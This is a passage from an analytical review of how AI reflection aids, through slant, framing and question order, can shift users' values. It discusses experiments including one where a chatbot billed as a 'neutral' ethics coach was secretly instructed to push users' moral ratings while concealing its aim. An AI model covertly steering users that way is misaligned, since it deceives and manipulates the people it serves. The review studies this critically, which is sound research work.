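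The researchers didn't score which option the advice favoured, so it is also unknown whether anybody's advice changed. A participant could feel more ambitious and still tell the poster to stay with his partner. Participants were also advising strangers, so they had nothing at stake. If their own relationship were in question, they might hold their priorities more firmly, or they might talk to the chatbot for hours and shift further.

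The three companies' models moved people in the same direction, but that isn't evidence that anyone intended it. All three worked from the same instructions, opening message and dilemmas, and any of these could have tilted the conversations. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely source is a leaning the models share. Other researchers have repeatedly found that commercial models express values typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, where people tend to put more weight on personal achievement. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also didn't include a human thinking partner. If a friend who asked the same questions would have had the same effect, the cause would have more to do with talking a problem through than with AI.

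The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three companies have since released successors. The result may not hold for those, or for the same models with other instructions. Repeating the experiment would take 200 people about half an hour each, which a large company could afford to do for every major release. The companies now have a reason to repeat it, given the rule that a leaning counts as a designer's own if an ordinary test would have revealed it.

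### A "neutral" coach with a target

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbots a target, unlike Rahman and colleagues, and hid it by making the chatbots talk like reflection aids. Their final sample was 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each event, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

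For four of the events, the chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but also told it to push the user's rating towards the other half of the scale. If the user had rated an event below 5, the chatbot was to bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of the person's role. If the rating was above 5, it was to bring up motives, pressure from the situation and ways to put things right. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing which way it was pushing. A fair-minded coach might raise almost any of these considerations, so a user who saw a single transcript would have trouble telling that the chatbot had a target.

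For the other four events, a control chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven people rated the events again about two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given any low ratings for the coach to raise.

| What happened between ratings | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach pushed for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
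| Coach pushed for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat about something unrelated | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

A serious problem with the experiment's design casts doubt on the coach's apparently strong and lasting effect in both directions. People's starting ratings determined which way the coach pushed them. But a rating on a given day depends partly on chance, such as how someone reads the question or what mood they are in. Unusually low ratings therefore tend to rise the next time, and unusually high ones tend to fall, even without coaching. This effect, called regression to the mean, moves ratings in the same direction as the coach was pushing.

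The sizes of the changes also fit regression to the mean, which predicts larger changes for ratings that start further from the average. Participants' starting ratings averaged about 6.1. The ratings that the coach tried to raise started 2.9 points below that average and rose by 1.25, while those it tried to lower started 1.4 points above it and fell by 0.5. Persuasion could produce the same pattern, since the low ratings had more room to move. The averages in the control row don't help distinguish the two explanations, because they combine high and low starting ratings, whose drifts offset each other.

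Teng and colleagues anticipated the objection and split the control events by whether people had first rated them above or below 5. Neither set of control ratings changed significantly over the five-minute chat, while the ratings that the coach had worked on did. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect, although the result for leniency only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.045).

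The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is weaker. By then, control events that people had first rated above 5 had also fallen, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the coach had lowered stayed about the same, which they take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control ratings would have narrowed the gap between the two groups. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last for coached events and for control events with similar starting ratings, but Teng and colleagues report only the change after the chat. Their claim of a lasting effect may be right, but these tests don't establish it.

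Even for the immediate result, the experiment can't separate the coach's influence from the effect of thinking again. People in the control chats talked about pets for five minutes, and many could presumably remember the number they had just given and repeat it. People who talked with the coach spent five minutes thinking about the event itself. Any discussion of the event might have led them to replace an extreme first answer with a more moderate one, and the coach nearly always pushed towards the middle, so the two effects would look alike. A later experiment could fix this by choosing the direction of the push at random and adding a chatbot that discusses the same event without pushing towards any answer.

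Participants found the coach and the control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. That seems likely, but the ratings are indirect evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it. The coach had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. When it argued for leniency, people judged the acts less immoral but did not significantly reduce the punishment. Amsalem and Zoizner found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour.

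The two chatbot experiments may differ on how long such effects last because they measured different things. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after people had moved on to a new dilemma, and found a shift that disappeared within minutes. Teng and colleagues asked people to rate the same event again, and reported a shift that lasted two weeks. A person may soon stop feeling ambitious but remember for weeks that the manager's relative had a sick child. If so, a reflection aid would influence people longest through the specific reasons it gives them about their own case. Neither experiment tested this directly.

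### Arguing about the defence budget

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can change people's views through framing alone, without lying. The 336 American participants said on an 8-point scale whether the US should cut or increase defence spending, exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and answered again. One chatbot favoured a cut, another favoured an increase, and the third had instructions to stay neutral.

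Support for spending fell by an average of 0.44 points among people who talked with the chatbot slanted toward a cut, rose by 0.18 with the one slanted toward an increase, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the increase chatbot's result differed from the neutral chatbot's by a statistically significant amount, so the larger fall with the cut chatbot may not be due to its slant.

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone makes manipulation easier. But they told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince the user", so their experiment measures the combined effect of framing and deliberate persuasion. They also told both chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, one by stressing lower deficits and the other by stressing essential spending. Because the same value can support opposite conclusions, a designer who checks only which values an aid mentions could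 miss a slant in how it applies them.

The researchers also report that many people moved away from a chatbot whose slant clashed with their politics. If this backfire effect were common, it would limit how far a slanted aid could push people, but the numbers show a weaker effect than that description suggests. Among conservatives who talked with the chatbot slanted toward a spending cut, 12 of 35 came to favour more spending, but so did 9 of 35 who talked with the neutral one. Wise and colleagues count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked with the chatbot slanted toward an increase as backfiring, but those 32 kept their initial rating and mostly changed how forcefully they argued for it. Only 7 of the 62 lowered their rating, a slightly smaller share than with the neutral chatbot.

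Dropout may also have skewed the sample. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or failed to complete the required steps. Connection errors would affect all three groups alike, but some people may have left because the chatbot annoyed them, in which case those who stayed would be more persuadable than average.

### Checking and correcting emphasis

These experiments suggest how designers could test their own aids. Designers need a comparison group that discusses the same dilemma for the same length of time, because a group that reads a text or chats about cats leaves too many other explanations open. Designers should measure people's priorities before the session, straight afterwards and a few days later, and record what people decide.

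Asking users whether the aid steered them won't be enough to find out whether it did. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of a system that helps the public examine rules for AI, participants regarded their final judgments as their own, yet the system's suggested questions led them to issues that they later raised. This is not a problem when a suggestion brings up something the person cares about. *AI-Voyager* recommends presenting suggested questions as some of several options and letting people ask their own. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants could type anything they liked after the opening message and still shifted, so letting people ask their own questions is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

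Wise and colleagues propose that a chatbot end each session with a list of the frames it emphasised, which might help more. Our job-seeker's list might show six exchanges about promotion and one about the relationship. They could then decide whether that reflected their priorities or the conversation had drifted, and ask for more on the relationship if it had. Nobody has yet tested whether people would use such a list. Meanwhile, a designer could count the frames in thousands of transcripts to learn whether conversations drifted the same way for everyone.

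The shift that Rahman and colleagues found was short-lived, which also suggests adding a delay. An aid could ask people to wait until the next day before acting on an answer, and then to say again what matters most to them before starting any new conversation. If they reopen the chat first, it may influence what they say again.

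## Whether thinking harder removes framing effects

Waiting a day before acting would also give people time to think. If thinking removes framing effects, an aid that makes people reflect will also remove the effect of its own slant, and designers needn't worry much about its exact wording. Equivalence framing is the cleanest test of whether thinking does this, because only the words differ.

### The disease problem

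In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans. Participants chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Some read the outcomes described as lives saved, and others read them described as deaths.

| Version | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
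| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so the certain option is the same in both rows. The gamble is the same too, because saving all 600 means nobody dies and saving nobody means all 600 die. Anyone who prefers the certain option in one version should apparently prefer it in the other, but support for it fell by 50 percentage points.

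Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that each extra life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. In 1992 they estimated that the value of a gain of *x* grows roughly as *x*<sup>0.88</sup>. With that exponent, and leaving aside how people distort probabilities, the lives-saved version works out as

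$$200^{0.88} \approx 106 \quad \text{for the certain option,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{3} \times 600^{0.88} \approx 93 \quad \text{for the gamble,}$$

so the certain option looks better. In the lives-lost version, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and the gamble about 186, so the gamble looks less bad.

Later researchers have repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) estimates the effect at about *d* = 0.6. A 2014 project involving many laboratories found the same, and a 2022 survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of similar size. When another team varied the numbers, the probabilities and the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the wording still shifted choices by about 26 percentage points on average, roughly half the original gap.

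Moral questions in general may be less sensitive to framing than the disease problem. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Among experiments that showed each person only one version, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, but it dropped to 0.22 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect of that size could still change a close decision.

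### Asking people for their reasons

Some early experiments suggested that thinking harder can reduce or remove framing effects. In 1994 Takemura asked some participants to justify their choice in the disease problem, and they showed no framing effect. In 2008 Almashat and colleagues had people list the advantages and disadvantages of each medical treatment before choosing one, which reduced the effect. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) cites both as evidence that more deliberate thought helps.

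Other experiments from the 1990s gave less clear results. In an earlier study by Takemura, people who had to justify their choice took the gamble 54% of the time when the outcomes were described as gains and 81% when they were described as losses. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect, because most people chose the gamble both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, reasonably object that a 27-point difference is a framing effect whether or not it crosses 50%. In 1997 Sieck and Yates reduced the effect, but only by having people think about a problem for 50 minutes. Even then, responses to the two versions of the disease problem differed by 18 points, though they didn't report whether that difference was statistically significant.

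LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a larger test, with 365 Princeton students and seven problems. Each student saw only one version of each problem, and half of them had to explain their choices briefly. The students also filled in a questionnaire measuring "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. Neither giving reasons nor enjoying thought reduced the effects. Of the 28 interactions LeBoeuf and Shafir tested, one was significant, about what chance would produce, and it showed a larger framing effect with more thought. When students chose between surgery and radiation for cancer, the switch from survival rates to mortality rates had a clear effect only on those who had to give reasons.

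However, asking for a brief rationale is a weak way to prompt reflection. A student can choose first and then write down whatever reason sounds best. Almashat and colleagues made people list reasons before choosing, which is closer to what a reflection aid does. So LeBoeuf and Shafir's result is evidence against the idea that any extra thought is enough to remove framing effects, but it doesn't rule out that a long, well-structured conversation could help.

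People who are reflective by temperament don't seem reliably protected from framing effects either. The 2018 experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, replaced the disease with a failing investment of 600 dollars. The researchers measured, among other things, need for cognition, comfort with numbers, open-mindedness and the ability to resist a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. None of these predicted who would choose in line with the frame. Kühberger's review also finds no consistent link between thinking style and framing.

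### Seeing both versions

Most of these experiments used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees one version and the researchers compare groups. Someone who reads only that 200 people will be saved gives just one answer, so even a careful thinker has no inconsistency to notice. In a within-subjects design, everyone sees both versions, and an attentive person may realise they are about to contradict themselves.

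LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 more students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. This time need for cognition did matter, with 79% of high scorers making the same choice twice, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording had affected both groups equally on their first answer. Overall, 25% of the students who began with the version about lives saved chose the gamble first, compared with 57% of those who began with lives lost. If the high scorers had seen the versions in the opposite order, many of them would presumably have made the opposite choice both times.

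In a conference poster, *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues found much the same with 1,846 people and six types of framing problem. Some participants had to answer quickly, some had to answer slowly, and a control group had neither instruction. Those who had to answer slowly were no more consistent than the control group. Some participants saw the two versions of a problem together, and others saw them at least a day apart. Seeing both together made people more consistent, but largely because they anchored on the first version they read and answered the second to match.

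More encouragingly, they found that people who were good with numbers, or good at resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong, were more consistent even when the two versions came on different days. This is some evidence against the null results on thinking style, since the sample was large and each person's score was based on twelve pairs of answers. It doesn't help designers much, though, because they can't give their users these traits. They can slow a conversation down, but that did little good here.

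These results also suggest caution about using a reworded question as a safeguard, where an aid asks it at the end of a session to check that the user's answer stays the same. A user who gives the same answer may have a settled preference, or may just remember what they said ten minutes ago.

### How wording affects which reasons come first

Query theory offers an explanation for why reflection often fails to help. It holds that people form a preference by searching memory for reasons, first for one option and then for the other. The early reasons make later ones harder to recall, so the option considered first ends up with more support. People start with reasons for the sure option when it is described as "200 people will be saved", which sounds attractive, but with reasons for the gamble when the sure option is described as "400 people will die", which sounds awful.

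Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested this by having people type their thoughts one at a time before choosing. Afterwards, participants labelled each thought according to which option it supported. The researchers then scored the order of the thoughts as

$$\text{order} = \frac{2(M_r - M_c)}{n},$$

where *M<sub>c</sub>* and *M<sub>r</sub>* are the middle positions in the list of thoughts favouring the certain option and the risky one, and *n* is the number of such thoughts. Someone who writes two thoughts in favour of the certain option and then two in favour of the gamble has middle positions of 1.5 and 3.5, and so scores +1. The opposite order gives −1.

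People who read about lives saved scored 0.40 on average, and people who read about deaths scored 0.14. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was clearer in a more vivid version about children with Ebola, at 0.45 against 0.01. On average, both groups listed more thoughts for the certain option than for the gamble, but the margin was wider among people who read about lives saved.

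These participants did roughly what users of a reflection aid are asked to do, and the wording still affected them. After listing about four thoughts each, 71% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 55% when they were described as lives lost. In the Ebola version, the figures were 74% and 44%. Neither experiment had a group that chose without listing thoughts, so listing them may have reduced the effect, but it didn't remove it.

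Changing which option people considered first did weaken the framing effect. In another experiment, Wall and colleagues told participants which option to find reasons for first. When people began with the option the wording favoured, the odds of choosing the certain programme were nearly six times as high when outcomes were described as lives saved rather than lives lost. When they began with the other option, the odds were only twice as high. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), which draws on 27 papers, finds a similar pattern, with the effect of framing on choice falling from *d* = 0.92 to 0.39.

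If query theory is right, telling users to think harder won't reduce framing effects much, because they will think harder about the reasons the wording has already brought to mind. An aid should instead ask first for the reasons its wording has pushed into the background. Asking first for the gamble's merits isn't neutral, because it reduces the framing effect by pushing users towards the gamble when the wording pushes them away from it. A designer therefore has to know which option a description favours before correcting it, and a wrong guess would leave the effect at full strength.

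On a simpler explanation, deliberation gives the first available response time to fade. Quick responses weaken if people don't act on them, and slower ones catch up. On this view, better choices after deliberation needn't come from better reasoning. In three small experiments on this idea, 175 school and university students chose between safe and risky shares of a piece of land. Those who had memorised a plan to think carefully showed smaller framing effects than the comparison students, but paid no more attention to which option was worth more on average.

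So reflection could make someone less responsive to the wording without improving their choice, and it could do harm when their first response is a good one. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let people pick a poster to hang at home. Those who had to deliberate about the choice were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. A job-seeker whose first response is "I'd miss him" may have noticed the most important fact about the decision, and an hour of questions could weaken that response.

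The two explanations have different implications for designers. If first responses fade, a pause should help however the user spends it, but query theory implies that a pause spent elaborating the first few reasons could entrench them. Lawson and colleagues' results don't settle the matter. When the versions came on different days, people who answered slowly were more consistent than those who hurried, but neither group differed clearly from people given no instructions about speed. It seems wise not to rush users, but extra time may not be enough to cancel out a slanted description.

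### Whether framing effects are mistakes

All this assumes that answering the two versions differently is a mistake. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They say that calling a framing effect irrational assumes both that the wording carries no relevant information and that a rational person always has a complete ranking of the options.

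Their first objection is that speakers rarely choose their words at random. In a 2006 experiment, Sher and McKenzie described a research team to participants, who then reported on it to a manager. Participants who had read about an impressive team were more likely to say how many of its projects had succeeded than those who had read about a poor one. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and it means that listeners can learn different things about a speaker's opinion from two logically equivalent descriptions.

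People do infer from the wording of a statistic how it compares with what is typical. In a 2017 experiment, Leong and colleagues told some people that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots and others that he had missed 60%. The first group thought him more valuable and tended to guess that typical players made fewer. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what was typical, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical problem.

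This is a good defence of the listener, but it doesn't excuse a careless designer. If a friend in the industry tells our job-seeker that nine in ten recruits stay past their first year, the job-seeker can reasonably infer that the figure is high compared with other companies. If an aid puts it that way because its instructions call for an encouraging tone, the same inference would be a mistake, since the wording reflects only those instructions. Even an accurate hint would be a problem in an aid that isn't supposed to recommend anything. The basketball result suggests giving people the comparison they would otherwise have to guess. The aid could say how many recruits stay at similar companies.

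McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that leakage explains the disease problem. Both options in each version have the same kind of wording, so for leakage to explain the results, that wording would have to hint that one option is better than the other.

David Mandel has a different explanation for that case. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain option could save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer than 200 in the second, which would make the usual pattern of answers sensible, as the research-methods blog Data Colada explains. In a 2014 experiment, Mandel found the standard effect among people who read the number as "at least", but not among those who read it as exact.

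This is suggestive, but people reported their interpretation after seeing the choice, and some may have settled on one that fitted their answer. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that the explanation extends to bets, where framing effects occur too. Someone offered a guaranteed 500 dollars is unlikely to think it means 500 or more.

Researchers have also tried completing the certain option's description. The gamble states what happens if it succeeds and if it fails, while the certain option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. Kühberger found that the framing effect disappears when the certain option says that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. This fits Mandel's account, but also the view that people are drawn to an option that contains only good news. A designer can have the aid state both numbers without knowing which explanation is right.

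The second assumption McKenzie and colleagues reject is that people have complete preferences. Suppose our job-seeker thinks the relationship matters between two and three times as much as the job, but can't be more exact. They score staying at 5 for the relationship and 5 for the job, and moving at 4 and 7.5. Moving wins by 15.5 to 15 if the relationship counts double, but staying wins by 20 to 19.5 if it counts triple. Their values don't determine which option is better, so if one description leads them to stay and another to move, neither choice is an error.

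In *Rational framing effects*, Bermúdez (2022) defends some framing effects on related grounds, arguing that different frames can draw attention to different reasons. His standard example is Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. The argument is more persuasive for descriptions like these than for a switch between survival and mortality rates, which doesn't offer a new way of seeing the act.

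Kahneman thought that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them, but when McKenzie and colleagues asked people, they often found otherwise. In one experiment, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said that 80% are cured or that 20% remain sick. Reading arguments for and against made no significant difference. In another experiment, people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently tended to think this was reasonable, although that result covers only the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question.

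McDonald and colleagues take a harder line on moral judgments. They argue that if two judgments about equivalent cases can't both be correct, at least one is wrong, and a process that often produces wrong judgments isn't reliable. Someone with incomplete preferences can reply that neither judgment was wrong. Designers should worry either way, because the wording has either led the user into a mistake or settled a question that the user's own values had left open. The second is arguably worse for a reflection aid, since its users came to settle such questions for themselves.

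### When the aid supplies both the frame and the reflection

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave people a description and left them to think about it. A reflection aid gives the description and also guides the thinking. If it tells the job-seeker that one in ten recruits leave within a year and asks how they feel about that, they will probably mention a worry, and the aid's next question will be about that worry. After half an hour, the user will have thought hard, but mostly about something that might never have come up if the aid had said that nine in ten recruits stay at least a year.

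Two of the aids described earlier could compound a frame in this way. Reflecti-Mate asks follow-up questions about thoughts that users have left undeveloped, and some of those thoughts may have arisen only because of how an earlier question was worded. CONSIDER summarises the user's view, asks the user to confirm the summary, and then starts the debate from it. Query theory gives reason to expect this compounding, but neither team has tested whether it happens. A designer could do so by giving otherwise identical conversations two equivalent but differently worded openings and comparing users' final views.

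Users can't run this check themselves because each sees only one conversation, like a participant in a between-subjects experiment, and can't know what they would have said in the other.

An aid could avoid imposing its own description by asking users to describe the decision first and then keeping to their words, but this could reinforce the users' own frames. Someone who asks "should I give up my life here for a job?" has described moving as a loss, and an aid that keeps repeating the phrase will reinforce that description. Before users list any reasons, the aid could ask them to restate the choice in terms of what they would give up by staying. Lawson and colleagues' finding that people anchor on the first version they read suggests that this would help less than a designer might hope.

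## How question wording and order shape the answers

An aid can keep to the user's own description of a decision and still influence the user through its questions. Survey researchers have studied this problem since about 1940, because pollsters also want to learn what people think without influencing their answers. The researchers' main tool is the split-ballot test, in which they give random halves of a sample different versions of a question and compare the answers.

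Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, using these to form a judgment, and reporting it. A question can affect every stage. Suppose an aid asks our job-seeker, "What is holding you back from taking the job?" This presupposes that they want to take it and that something is in the way. It narrows what they try to recall to obstacles, so their partner comes to mind as one. It also implies that obstacles matter, since the aid could have asked about anything. "What makes you want to stay?" might bring up the same partner as a reason. If the aid then asks for a yes or no, someone whose honest answer is "not this year" can't report it.

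### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said no when pollsters asked whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy. Only 46% said yes when asked whether the country should forbid them, although forbidding something and not allowing it seem to be the same. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and again found a large gap.

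The usual explanation, according to *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), is that "forbid" has extreme connotations. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap to people who don't care either way and so say no to both questions. Rugg's two figures would both result if 46 people in 100 wanted a ban and another 16 were indifferent. Later experiments suggest that the two wordings measure the same attitude but people express it differently.

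A pollster can tolerate this effect of wording, but an AI aid acts on the answer. An undecided job-seeker may say no to both "Would you rule out moving?" and "Are you willing to move?" If the aid takes the first "no" as willingness and asks which neighbourhood they would like, it has assumed a preference they never expressed. The wording may also affect how people think about what comes next. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found that people's attitudes changed more when the issue was whether to forbid something than when it was whether to allow it.

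### What the previous question does

In a 1948 experiment that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported in 1950, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) discusses the standard explanation, a norm of evenhandedness. Most respondents wanted Russia to admit American reporters, and after saying so, they felt they should admit Russian reporters in return. That looks more like moral reasoning than error. An aid might prompt similar reasoning by asking our job-seeker whether they would want their partner to turn down a good offer for their sake.

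Fairness requires only that people treat the two sides alike, and question order can affect whether they treat both strictly or generously. In a 1947 poll, 23% of Americans would let labour unions contribute to political campaigns when that question came first, but only 16% when it followed one about businesses. Support for contributions by businesses rose from 14% to 24% when the question about them came second. So evenhandedness made people stricter or more generous depending on which group they were asked about first.

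Stark and colleagues repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, support for contributions by businesses was still 4 to 6 points higher when that question came second. The effect was no smaller among more educated people.

In a 2002 review of Gallup polls, David Moore sorted order effects into four types. The percentages below come from Wang and Busemeyer (2013), *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, and exclude people who chose neither answer.

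| Type of effect | Pair of questions | "Yes" when asked first | "Yes" when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: answers move closer together | Is Bill Clinton honest? Is Al Gore? | 53% and 76% | 59% and 67% |
| Contrast: answers move apart | Is Newt Gingrich honest? Is Bob Dole? | 48% and 69% | 41% and 71% |
| Additive: both rise | Do many white people dislike Black people? Do many Black people dislike white people? | 42% and 46% | 54% and 56% |
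| Subtractive: both fall | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? Should Joe Jackson? | 66% and 48% | 54% and 36% |

An aid could produce any of these effects. Asking about the job-seeker's dream job first might make the actual offer look dull, a contrast effect. But if the two jobs seemed alike, enthusiasm for the dream job could carry over to the offer. The types describe results pollsters have already seen, so a designer still has to test any new pair of questions.

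### The QQ equality

Order effects do follow one surprisingly exact rule. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, call it the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". If people answer two yes-or-no questions, A and B, one straight after the other, the share who give different answers to the two should be the same in both orders:

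$$p(A_yB_n) + p(A_nB_y) = p(B_yA_n) + p(B_nA_y).$$

Here *p*(*A<sub>y</sub>B<sub>n</sub>*) is the probability that someone who hears A first says yes to A and then no to B. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the percentages were

$$4.47 + 17.67 = 22.14 \quad \text{with Clinton first,} \qquad 19.91 + 2.55 = 22.46 \quad \text{with Gore first.}$$

The order still mattered a good deal. When the question about Gore came first, the share who called both men honest was 56%, up from 49%, and the share who called neither honest was 21%, down from 29%. But the share who answered differently about the two men barely changed.

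The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum mechanics, where the order of measurements also matters. Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow points to an answer, the more likely that answer is. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, so the next question starts from there. The equality follows because the angle between two answers is the same whichever comes first. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so researchers can't tune it to fit their data.

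Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 people, and on two laboratory experiments. Inside Science reports that it held whenever the two questions were asked back to back. Seventy surveys are much stronger evidence than one, because in a single survey with about 440 people in each order, such as the Clinton and Gore poll, a difference of five points could be due to chance.

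The baseball poll broke the rule, because 34% of respondents answered the two questions differently from each other in one order and 19% did in the other. Before each question, the pollsters had explained the gambling scandal that made the player ineligible. Wang and Busemeyer say the rule holds only if nothing except the previous answer changes the context. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the explanations could count as part of the questions, in which case the rule should have held.

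None of this shows that brains are quantum devices. *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (2015) points out that data can obey the equality without coming from a standard quantum model, even though any such model must obey it. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), by Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues including Busemeyer, shows that the conventional version can't explain order effects while also explaining people's tendency to repeat an answer when asked the same question again.

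A designer also can't use the equality to decide which order is better or to predict how large an order effect will be, but it could be useful as a check. If the results of a split-ballot test of two consecutive questions don't satisfy it, something besides the order has probably changed, such as a remark the aid made between the questions. Chatbots make such remarks constantly, so the equality is unlikely to hold across a whole conversation.

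### Answers from the top of the head

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains order effects by assuming that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, that they answer by averaging whichever are salient at that moment, and that recently raised considerations are more likely to be salient. One respondent, a teacher, wanted the government to spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may not have changed their mind, since both concerns could have been there all along.

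The rival account holds that people have settled attitudes, and that vague or slanted questions distort their reports of them. Both accounts can explain why only about half of Americans gave the same answer to some political questions when interviewers returned after six months, but they have different implications for reflection. If the job-seeker already has a settled preference, an aid can ask about it in several ways and let the distortions cancel out. But if Zaller and Feldman are right, the job-seeker may construct the preference during the conversation, partly out of the questions.

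In a simple version of their model, the job-seeker has ten equally strong considerations, six for staying and four for going, and chooses the side with the most considerations that come to mind. If one comes to mind at random, they choose to stay 60% of the time. With nine random draws, counting repeats, this rises to 73%, so thinking longer makes their answer more likely to match the majority of the full set.

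If the aid's questions make each career consideration twice as likely to come to mind, the person stays 43% of the time with one draw and only 33% with nine. Longer reflection then makes them more likely to reach the answer that the questions favour.

Zaller and Feldman expected extra thought to make answers more reliable. In a 1987 survey, interviewers had some respondents say what came to mind about each side of an issue before answering. Their answers were no more consistent when they were asked again a month later. Among the least politically aware, the correlation between the two answers about government job guarantees was 0.45 for those who listed their thoughts first and 0.68 for those who answered straight away. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the ordinary version of the question let people with no interest in the issue opt out. Still, the result doesn't support the idea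 that listing thoughts first leads people to a stable view.

Which account is right probably depends on the person. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and others in which question order shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought important. Order had no effect on other people, but many users of a reflection aid probably have mixed feelings. Wording doesn't always matter either. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that reframing questions changed support in two of four issue areas, and later acknowledged that some attitudes are harder to shape than his model allowed.

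### Two sets of questions about the job offer

In the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant shows a colleague how to get opposite poll results on national service by asking different questions beforehand. Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* reports that the polling company tried this on 2,158 British adults in 2024. Half answered questions about youth unemployment, teenage crime and discipline in schools, and 45% of them then favoured bringing national service back. The other half answered questions about war and about giving young people guns, and 34% of them favoured bringing it back.

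The results reprinted in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024) don't isolate the effect of the earlier questions, because the last question also changed. In one version, people were asked whether they would favour national service, and in the other, whether they would oppose it. The two sequences below avoid that problem by ending with the same question, and neither contains any advice.

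| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did you hope to be doing at work by now? | What does a good week look like for the two of you? |
| 2 | How much of that can you do in your present job? | Which parts of that depend on living where you do? |
| 3 | What could the two of you do with the extra money? | What did your partner say when you told him about the offer? |
| 4 | What might your partner enjoy about a new city? | Who would you each turn to there after a bad day? |
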